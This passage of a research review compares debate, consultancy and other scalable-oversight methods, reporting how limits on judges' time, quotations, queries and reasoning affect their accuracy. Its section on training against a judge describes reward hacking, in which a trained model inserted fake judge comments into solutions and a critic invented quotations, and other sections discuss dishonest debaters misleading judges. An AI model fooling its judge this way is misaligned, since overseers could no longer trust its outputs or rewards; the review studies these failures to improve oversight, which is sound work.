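Debaters did not use their full quotation allowance. Together they quoted an average of 362 new characters per round, over 2.7 rounds, from stories averaging 27,700 characters:

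362 × 2.7 / 27,700 = 0.035, or 3.5 percent of the story

Consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story, more than debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. A debater can quote what the opponent leaves out, but a judge facing a dishonest consultant has to guess what is missing and ask for it. Judges had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52 percent of the consultancies they got wrong.

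In one debate, for example, the judge had to decide why a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War" sold weapons to Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70 percent chance and asked its defender for the full conversation about the sale. The defender eventually replied that the passage exceeded the quotation limit and quoted only part of it. Meanwhile, the opponent quoted a passage in which the spy leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended the debate 99 percent sure of the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, a single consultant defended the wrong answer, and the judge did not find the right one.

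Judges could also miss evidence by stopping too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after one round, before either debater had answered the other. In another 8 percent, they stopped immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. But judges got only about 24 debates wrong, so correcting the six or so that ended after one round would have raised accuracy from 84 to 88 percent.

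Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the stories but replaced the human debaters with language models. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Software marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the story's wording. There was no separate limit on quotations, but the whole transcript could contain no more than 900 words:

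debate: 3 rounds × 2 debaters × 150 words = 900 words

consultancy: 3 rounds × 1 consultant × 300 words = 900 words

Khan and colleagues introduced equal length limits partly to test whether debate had done better in earlier trials only because its transcripts were longer. Even a transcript made entirely of quotations would have contained less than a fifth of a 5,000-word story.

Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. With only the question and two answers, they were right 60 percent of the time, although this was on a separate set of 24 questions. Accuracy with debate stayed between 86 and 92 percent across experiments with different prompts, argument lengths and versions of GPT-4.

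Khan and colleagues did not have people read the full stories, so the ceiling has to come from elsewhere. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5 percent for similar questions. With that figure and the 60 percent floor, the share of the gap recovered is:

debate: (88 − 60) / (92.5 − 60) = 86 percent

consultancy: (78 − 60) / (92.5 − 60) = 55 percent

Time was probably not a serious limit for these judges. Khan and colleagues paid them $35 an hour and describe no countdown. They collected 6,476 judgments over more than a thousand hours, or about nine minutes each. An average reader takes about three and a half minutes to read 900 words.

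### Why Khan and colleagues hid the text

Before choosing QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on tests where the judge had the same information as the debaters. When GPT-4 played every role, debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting the model on nine of ten tests. They also tried a weaker judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, with GPT-4 debaters, but saw no improvement, and suspected this was because Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments.

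They explain that hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the debaters, while a judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the debate. Hiding the text also let them use their best model as a judge without giving it enough information to answer alone. QuALITY also made wrong answers easier to defend. Models trained to be honest often concede when told to defend a wrong answer, but a long story usually contains quotations that make such an answer look plausible.

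Debate therefore succeeded on QuALITY in a setting the researchers chose after debate had failed in others. The result is still useful evidence about judges who lack information, but not about judges who have all the information and reason less well.

### How access to the story could reverse the result

Reading arguments leaves a judge less time to search the story. In the single-turn experiment, the two arguments could total 1,000 characters excluding quotations, which is about 167 words, or 38 seconds of reading. A judge who skims at 450 words a minute can cover 675 words of the story in 90 seconds, but only about 390 in the remaining 52. The arguments therefore have to help the judge more than skimming another 285 words of the story would.

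The judges seem to have noticed this trade-off. The median judge took 54 seconds with the story and quotations, and 57 seconds when the task also included arguments. Three extra seconds is not enough to read even one full-length argument, so many judges must have skipped or skimmed the arguments, or made time for them by spending less on the story and quotations.

But a shortage of time cannot be the whole explanation. Arguments of the same length would take up only 13 percent of a five-minute limit, yet they did not help in the two-turn experiment either. Perhaps judges who could see the story and the best quotations from each side already had most of what the arguments offered, whereas a judge who cannot open the story can learn what happens in it only from the arguments.

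The studies also compared debate with different alternatives. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed in each comparison.

| Study | Access to the story | Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | Quotations and arguments vs. story alone | +1.0 to +5.2 |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | Quotations and arguments vs. quotations | −1.6 to −4.6 |
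| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 5 minutes per judgment | Quotations and arguments vs. quotations | −2.0, then −2.6 after rebuttals |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | Debate vs. consultancy | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | Debate vs. consultancy | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | Debate vs. no help | +28 |

The negative results come from testing whether arguments help judges who already have quotations. Parrish and colleagues would have found a small gain of 1 to 5 points if they had counted the quotations as part of the debate and compared it with the story alone. The positive results do count the quotations as part of the debate. Neither study that hid the story gave human judges quotations without arguments.

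The amount of quoted text was probably similar. Michael and colleagues' judges saw an average of about 980 characters of quotations per debate. In the single-turn experiment, the two sides could quote up to 1,200 characters if they used the average number of quotations. The main difference is that one group could also look at the rest of the story.

Two findings by Khan and colleagues suggest that quotations also mattered most when the story was hidden. Thirteen of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. GPT-4-Turbo was also more accurate as a judge with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because free-form argument helped the side with the wrong answer. It is unknown whether people would also do better with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they thought human readers would find a transcript with both more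 natural.

Judges who had the story also had less room to improve. They scored about 75 percent with quotations and no arguments in the two-turn experiment, while untimed readers of QuALITY scored 93.5 percent. That left less than 20 points to gain, compared with more than 30 for Khan and colleagues' judges, who started at 60 percent.

### Other explanations for the reversal

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result differed from the earlier ones. Their judges could not see the story, could question the debaters, and could keep the debate going until they were satisfied.

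Judges' ability to ask questions is probably not the main reason. Khan and colleagues let judges comment after each round in some debates and gave them a finished transcript in others, and judges were equally accurate in both.

The threat of a reply is harder to rule out. A debater who expects a rebuttal has a reason to avoid claims the opponent can disprove. The two-turn experiment reused arguments from the single-turn experiment, whose writers had no opponent to answer them. The writers of the rebuttals had the last word, so they didn't face the threat of a reply either. In Michael and colleagues' debates, another round was always possible.

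The benefit of debate also depends on the debaters' skill. Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4, and judges were right in 78 percent of its debates and 80 percent of its consultancies, so adding an opponent didn't help. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74 percent if it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer misled judges 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4.

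Better debaters can therefore increase debate's advantage over consultancy, but skill alone does not explain why arguments failed to help judges who had the story. Judges who could not see the story reached 78 percent accuracy even with GPT-4's weak debates, after usually starting with close to 50 percent confidence in each answer. The researchers rated the arguments in the two-turn experiment as good, but they still did not help the judges.

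The questions also differed. Both studies that hid the story used hard QuALITY questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Khan and colleagues also required those readers to agree that the question was unambiguous. In the two-turn experiment, the researchers noticed that some questions were about interpretation, such as a story's mood, and that both answers had some merit. Debate can hardly lead judges to the right answer when both sides have a good case. A few such questions remained in Michael and colleagues' study too, and they blamed a flawed question or answer for 13 percent of the errors in debates.

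Pay and selection probably affected how carefully judges read. The single-turn judges earned more per hour by working faster, while judges in the studies that hid the story earned an hourly wage. After two weeks of training and testing, Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their 30 recruits, chosen for how often they agreed with other judges and how well they explained their decisions. Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly experienced debaters. But Parrish and colleagues kept only the better half of their judges for the two-turn experiment and still found no benefit from arguments.

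None of these four studies varied access to the story while keeping the judges, questions and debates the same. Hiding the story is the most likely reason for the reversal, because judges who can't read it need the debaters, and Elasky and colleagues saw a similar change with AI judges. But the threat of a reply and clearer questions may also have contributed.

### Seven minutes without the web, twenty minutes with it

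Recchia and colleagues tested judges who lacked knowledge rather than access to a text. In their first study, judges spent about seven minutes per question and could consult only a language model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

People who had read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who had only talked to the model. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither group beat the model's 75 percent. The arguments made people less likely to adopt the model's answer, and more accurate when that answer was wrong. But the model was wrong on only one question in four, so this had little effect on the overall score.

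Participants might have done better with more time and a way to check the model's claims, so the second study loosened both limits. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and gave each one 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens. They could use any website but no AI tools.

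Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of questions to research. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list suggested looking up the exact meanings of two verbs. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought at least one item on the list was likely to point a layperson in the right direction, although often fewer than half of the items were useful.

People with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would again have scored 75 percent. If participants spent the suggested 20 minutes on each question, they did about 1,700 hours of research without improving on that score. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Aslett and colleagues found something similar when people searched online to check false news articles.

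The first 67 participants earned a flat rate for each question, and those with the list did slightly worse than those without it. The other 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer, and the list made no significant difference to their accuracy. Even with this bonus, neither those with the list nor those without it scored above 75 percent. These judges had no time pressure and could use search, but they were still not good at catching the model's mistakes.

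These results do not directly contradict the studies that hid the story. Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate, and their participants always knew or could find out which answer the model preferred. Their baseline was also harder to beat, because always agreeing with the model scored 75 percent, compared with about 50 percent for always agreeing with Michael and colleagues' consultants.

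A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Michael and colleagues' judges were right about 60 percent of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. If the two kinds of consultancy were equally common, judges must have been right about 88 percent of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer, to give an average of 74. If the consultant had been right three-quarters of the time, and the judges had behaved the same way, they would have scored:

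0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 60 = 81 percent

Debate's advantage would then have been about 3 points instead of 10. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

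## Limits on model judges: queries, context and reasoning length

Testing people under many combinations of limits is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as judges instead. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls to language models for their 2024 comparison of oversight methods. A model also keeps no memory of earlier trials, so the same judge can answer the same question with and without a limit.

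Researchers can weaken a model judge by choosing a smaller model, showing it less text, allowing it fewer queries about hidden material, or letting it write fewer tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before it decides. The first method replaces the judge with a less able one, while the others restrict what the same model can see or do. However, capping reasoning comes close to lowering the model's ability, because a model does much of its thinking by writing. Researchers can set a model's size separately from the other limits, so they can combine the two kinds of weakness in one experiment by testing a large judge and a small one under each limit in turn.

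Models do not always respond to help as people do. Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent and GPT-5.2's from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than people's and more room to lower it.

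### A few questions to an oracle

An experiment in April 2026 tested judge models of different sizes, each under different limits on the number of facts it could check. The experimenter had a model write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, then 106 questions that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to another's.

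Two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, either the same model or an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, saw only the debate. It could then ask an "oracle", another copy of the larger model with access to the description, whether the description supported particular claims. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

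The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, which is also how often the judge was wrong.

| Questions allowed | 70-billion judge | 8-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges made more errors with a small number of questions than with none. The larger judge had little room to improve, since it was wrong in only 6 of 318 debates without questions. With one question it was wrong in 28, so at least 22 of its 312 correct verdicts, or 7 percent, became errors. For the smaller judge, two questions turned at least 24 of 259 correct verdicts, or 9 percent, into errors. The judges' answers were slightly random, so a few verdicts would have changed even without questions.

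The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without asking questions but got wrong when it could ask them. About 60 percent of the larger judge's new errors began when it asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and the oracle rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but did not mention a dispute. The oracle answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable.

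In about 80 percent of the smaller judge's new errors, the judge instead asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and, when the oracle confirmed it, decided that the debater was right about the whole question. A perfect oracle would prevent the first kind of error but not this one, because the judge chose a bad question and drew a bad inference from the answer. A judge that can check only one or two claims is also likely to give each result too much weight.

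The judge's size affected its error rate more than the number of questions allowed. With the same number of questions, the smaller judge's error rate was 13 to 18 percentage points higher than the larger judge's. Changing the number from zero to five never changed either judge's error rate by more than 7.5 points.

The evidence on the number of questions is weaker than it looks in the table. The 318 debates came from three transcripts on each of the 106 debate questions, so they were not independent. Some of the smaller judge's changes, such as the rise from 18.6 to 21.4 percent, could easily be chance. Only 39 debates tested the larger judge with 20 questions. If its true error rate were still 5.3 percent, as it was with five questions, it would still have had about a 12 percent chance of making no errors in 39 independent debates. The result does not establish that accuracy recovers once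 a judge can check enough.

The larger judge was also as capable as the debaters, so its only disadvantage was a lack of information. It was still right 98 percent of the time without that information, which suggests that the dishonest arguments were weak. If the dishonest debaters had been more persuasive, the judge might have made more errors for the oracle to correct.

### Judges with and without the article

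In 2024, Kenton and colleagues varied both the judge and its access to information, using models that are now far out of date. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, the weakest, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

On the three reading tasks, where only the debaters saw the article, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate than answering without a debate. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the article itself. Even weak judges were more accurate with the whole text than with the parts that two stronger debaters chose to share.

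The results were less encouraging on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little compared with answering alone, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from debaters that were copies of itself. If so, debate can help only judges whose ability falls between those two.

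The researchers also asked judges to reason in writing before deciding, which either made no significant difference or reduced accuracy. The researchers suspect that weak judges followed their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

### Weak judges with nothing hidden

By 2026, models were good enough for a clearer test. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a second copy of that model criticize the solution. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and everything the two wrote, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution and there was no critic.

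The table shows how judging performance changed when the researchers added a critic. Performance is the average of two scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. The last column, from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change with a critic | Judges that checked, without and with a critic |
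|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% (logic) | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% (logic) | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% (code) | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% (code) | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% (code) | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The number of problems a judge could solve alone did not predict whether a critic would help it. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13 percent of the logic puzzles but gained 14 points with a critic. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested their objections. The judges that gained nothing checked less once a critic was present, apparently because they treated its objection as something to summarize rather than test.

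One programming problem was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The solution rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes, n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through a case with three nodes and a total of 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and changed its verdict.

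In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss-20B judge drew up a table of checks that included zero, but it treated the program as having a special rule for zero that was not in the code. It dismissed the objection with high confidence, even though it had been shown the right evidence.

Where debate helped, it lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points, and judges rejected roughly the same share of correct solutions as before. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message brought no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

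A judge that cannot evaluate a dispute may do better if the stronger models settle it first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that disagreed could look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers. On difficult exam questions, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with debate.

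Their mathematical model explains why this should help weak judges most. If the judge accepts whatever the two models agree on, its accuracy is roughly:

accuracy = P(agree on the right answer) + q × P(still disagree)

Here q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of an unresolved dispute. Suppose the models agree on the right answer 50 percent of the time, agree on a wrong one 20 percent of the time, and still disagree the other 30 percent. A judge that can only guess between two sides scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65 percent, compared with 50 percent in a debate. A judge that picks the right side 90 percent of the time scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 77 percent, less than the 90 percent it would score by judging every dispute itself. The method also depends on the models trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat it, and debate was designed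 for that case.

### When the other model trains against the judge

In all of these experiments, the judge only scored finished answers. If its verdicts also serve as rewards in training, the trained model can learn to exploit the mistakes the judge tends to make, which is called reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only solutions, the trained model learned to insert fake comments from the judge. About 90 percent of its solutions contained them by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

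When the researchers also trained a critic to attack the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when an answer key replaced the judge:

gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 percent

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Models learned to fool it faster than they had learned to fool the normal judge. Letting the solver rebut the critic now helped, although an extra round had made no difference with the normal judge. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with only a critic.

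With the weakened judge, the critic also became less honest, often inventing quotations from the solution. Even with the normal judge, a critic with no word limit wrote longer and longer messages and soon won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. In this case, restricting what the judge read protected it, but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors.

These results could mean that a judge is easy to exploit simply because it is weak, or because it is weak compared with the model in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges saw grade-school math problems and proposed solutions, but no answer key, and had to reply yes or no without reasoning.

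Wang measured how far each judge's false positive rate rose as a share of how far it could have risen. When the smaller model trained against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the rate went from 16 to 47 percent:

(47 − 16) / (100 − 16) = 37 percent

The size of a judge's advantage did not alone determine how long it stayed reliable. A 3-billion-parameter judge overseeing the smaller model had a bigger advantage than a 7-billion-parameter judge overseeing the larger one, but its false positive rate rose halfway to the maximum after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

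Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training ended up being fooled less. A judge's advantage over the trained model had no clear relationship with how much it was fooled, but 12 pairings were too few to show that the judge's own ability mattered more. The judge was at least as large as the trained model in every pairing but one, and in that one the two solved about the same number of problems. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges overseeing models that are better than they are.

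Parameter count predicted a judge's weakness poorly. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the false positive rate rose 37 percent of the way to the maximum for Qwen, 67 percent for Llama and 85 percent for OLMo. The solutions that fooled them were often fluently written but contained ordinary mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one in which the trained model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

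### A judge that sees four cells of an image

The cleanest way to study a limited view is to remove language. In the 2018 paper that proposed debate, a judge had to classify an image from a few pixels that the debaters chose. A newer version divides each image into 36 cells and shows only four to the judge, a small image classifier.

The judge recognized 60.6 percent of handwritten digits when it saw four random cells of each image. When a program picked the four most helpful cells for each image, the same judge recognized 99.2 percent, matching a classifier that saw whole images. The entire difference came from which cells the judge saw.

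The experimenters then had programs try to influence the judge. In consultancy, one program named a digit and chose all four cells to support it. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four cells. Because the programs searched through the possible choices, the results could not be due to poor debating, as they might be with language models.

The outcome depended on whether the judge's training accounted for someone choosing the cells. The first judge had trained only on random cells. The harder a consultant searched for persuasive cells, the less often it named the right answer, because it found misleading combinations that the judge was confident about. Debate largely prevented this. With both sides searching as hard as possible, the right answer won 5 to 23 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy, across six sets of images.

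The experimenters also trained judges on cells that the programs had chosen, and told the judges which answer the first program was defending. On the digits, these judges were right 94.4 percent of the time in consultancy and 93.3 to 94.1 percent in two-turn debates. Debate no longer had an advantage, which suggests that it had mainly helped judges that treated selected evidence as a random sample.

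That may not hold for text, because random lines from a book will rarely answer a question about it, whereas four random cells often point to the right digit. The programs also could not explain anything, and an explanation might help a judge that has all the evidence but cannot work out what follows from it.

### Whether longer reasoning makes up for a smaller model

A cap on reasoning would imitate lower ability well if more reasoning could make a small judge as good as a large one. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The judges decided whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct, using either 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, or up to 8,192. The table shows results for the five Qwen3 judges.

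| Parameters | Accuracy with 10 tokens | Accuracy with up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| 8 billion | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| 14 billion | 89.5% | 87.9% |

Reasoning helped the smallest judge most, but even with 8,192 tokens of reasoning it closed only about half the gap to the one-word verdicts of the next size up, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The 4-billion judge closed less than a fifth of its gap to the 8-billion judge, and the two largest judges did worse with reasoning than without. In the older Qwen2.5 family, however, the 1.5-billion judge with reasoning beat the one-word verdicts of the 3- and 7-billion judges.

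The effect also depended on the task. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 71.4 to 94.6 percent on a test of what pronouns refer to. On mathematics, however, 8 of 13 judges did better with one-word verdicts. Laddha and colleagues gave every judge the correct answer, so checking a mathematics solution mostly meant comparing two numbers, which takes little reasoning.

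Judges with no answer key showed the opposite pattern. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses with reasoning on or off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming, where the judge had to check each step. It helped little with questions about knowledge or safety, and sometimes reduced accuracy by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Larger judges gained less from reasoning than smaller ones.

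*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's score by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. But it also concluded that a model needs a minimum level of capability to judge reliably.

Most of the benefit of reasoning seems to come early. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as a judge of very long videos at four levels of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 51.7 to 59.2 percent as the average number of tokens the judge wrote increased from 364 at the lowest level to 1,035 at the next. Nearly doubling that to 1,948 tokens added only half a percentage point, and the judge was still less accurate than people.

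Showing the same judge each video frame in more detail improved its accuracy by at most 1.3 points and roughly doubled the cost. Playing the sound at double speed cut the judge's input from 84,000 to 60,000 tokens, and its accuracy rose slightly. The judge's main difficulty was finding the relevant moment in the video.

A reasoning cap also has to be low enough to restrict the judge. In *PlaylistEval*, the judge wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens on average even at the highest level, so a cap of 8,192 would rarely have affected it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, where doubling a model's cap from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens raised its accuracy on exam questions by only 0.21 percentage points. Experimenters who want to weaken a judge this way should first measure how much it writes without a cap.

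## Telling haste from weaker ability

The main objection to time limits is that they may lower accuracy mainly by making judges skip steps, such as reading the second half of a story or testing a program on an unusual input. Judges would take those steps if they had more time, whereas a real capability gap remains however long they work. If so, researchers can learn from timed experiments how to help busy people, but not how to help people supervise a system they cannot follow.

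Two studies from October 2026 show how these failures differ. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers, apparently language models, checked briefs that might contain a wrong figure. When told that the drafter made mistakes 3 percent of the time, although the true rate was 30 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that got through were in reviews where they never looked. These reviewers skipped a step they could perform well, in this case out of misplaced trust.

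In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by contrast, 36 people oversaw AI agents working for them. These overseers ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. More time for the same kinds of tests would not have helped them much.

### Two judges with the same score

The speed-accuracy curve shows why one time limit cannot separate these cases. Suppose that an able but slow judge has a final level of 0.9 and a rate of 0.1 per minute, while a weak judge has a final level of 0.36 and a rate of 1 per minute. With no delay for either judge, the curve gives these scores above guessing:

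| Minutes allowed | Able judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

At five minutes, both judges would get about 68 percent of two-option questions right. The able judge would learn much more with extra time, but the weak judge has already learned nearly everything they ever will.

The same oversight method can affect these judges very differently. Suppose a tool finds the relevant passages and doubles the speed at which both judges work. At five minutes, the able judge's score rises from 0.35 to 0.57, while the weak judge's stays at 0.36. Suppose a different tool explains difficult steps without making anyone faster, and raises both the weak judge's final level and their five-minute score from 0.36 to 0.54. Explanations would help the able judge little, since even a perfect final level of 1 would raise their five-minute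 score only to 0.39. Researchers who used hurried experts to stand in for weak judges would therefore choose the first tool and nearly miss the value of the second.

Some real tools seem to improve speed but not accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

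### Overseers who really are short of time

The usual reply is that hurried judges are realistic because real overseers are in a hurry too. Patent examiners are the best-documented case. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had the most generous time allowance, the US Patent Office would grant nearly 20 percent fewer patents.

People who review AI output may face the same shortage, as Naito argues. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 reports a month, each needing 30 minutes of review, and the reviewers have 200 hours. Reviewing every report fully would take 500 hours, so they must either leave 600 reports unread or give each report 12 minutes. An experiment with a 12-minute limit would realistically test the second policy.

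The reply justifies conclusions about a particular kind of workplace if the experiment's judges, task and time limit resemble those in it. If people with three minutes per answer approve more wrong answers from one model than from another, a company whose raters have three minutes should worry. But experimenters have rarely set their limits by timing real overseers. Worledge and colleagues knew that attorneys spent about four minutes on a case, yet gave law students, who were less experienced, ten minutes.

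The reply does not justify conclusions about systems that people could not evaluate even with unlimited time. Haste and weaker ability also have different remedies. An organization with hurried reviewers can hire more of them, or review fewer items properly. The able judge in the example could spend 500 minutes giving 100 answers five minutes each, or about 17 answers 30 minutes each. If those 17 were chosen at random, the second plan would provide far more reliable verdicts from which to estimate how often the AI system is wrong. The weak judge's verdicts would be no better with 30 minutes than with five, so spending longer on each answer would only mean checking fewer answers.

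### What people leave out under time pressure

*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* distinguishes a time constraint, which exists whenever a task has a deadline, from time pressure, which people experience only if the deadline makes them feel they must cope with limited time. A judge can therefore have a deadline without feeling time pressure.

In simple tasks, people under time pressure use less of the evidence. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* found that participants classifying an object most likely used all four of its features with no time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure. In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, participants relied mainly on one feature when they had the least time and gave the others more weight as time increased.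 In these tasks, people dropped the less informative evidence first. Knowing what to drop required some understanding of the task, which a less able judge may lack.

But using less information can take longer. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, compared two simple rules for choosing between options. "Tallying" counts the points in favor of each, while "take-the-best" goes by the most important point that separates them. Take-the-best uses less information, but it was slower and time pressure impaired it more, because people had to find the important point among the others. When the researchers changed the format to make that point easier to find, the result reversed. How an experimenter lays out a story or a debate could therefore change how much a time limit impairs judges.

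Time pressure can also make wording more influential. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which hurried people searched for less information. They also became more cautious when a choice was described in terms of gains and took more risks when it was described in terms of losses. If judges of AI answers react similarly, a persuasive system will have more influence over them when they are hurried.

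*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) reports the most useful experiment for setting time limits. In the experiment, 295 students worked on 18 puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people pick the figure that completes a visual pattern. The students were randomly assigned to have no time limit, 20 minutes or 10 minutes. The timed groups saw a countdown.

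Students with a 20-minute limit solved fewer puzzles than students without one, a difference in accuracy of 0.35 standard deviations. The limit should hardly have mattered, because students without one took 11.9 minutes on average and nearly all of them finished within 20. The group with the limit ran out of time on only 0.22 percent of the puzzles, but they worked faster from the first puzzle and finished in 10.1 minutes on average.

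Students with a time limit were less accurate even when Gonthier compared them with students who had spent the same time on a puzzle, so speed alone did not account for their lower scores. Students with 10 minutes also reported using the most effective strategy less, which is to work out the missing figure before looking at the options. They did not report checking each option in turn instead, and Gonthier suspects they guessed more.

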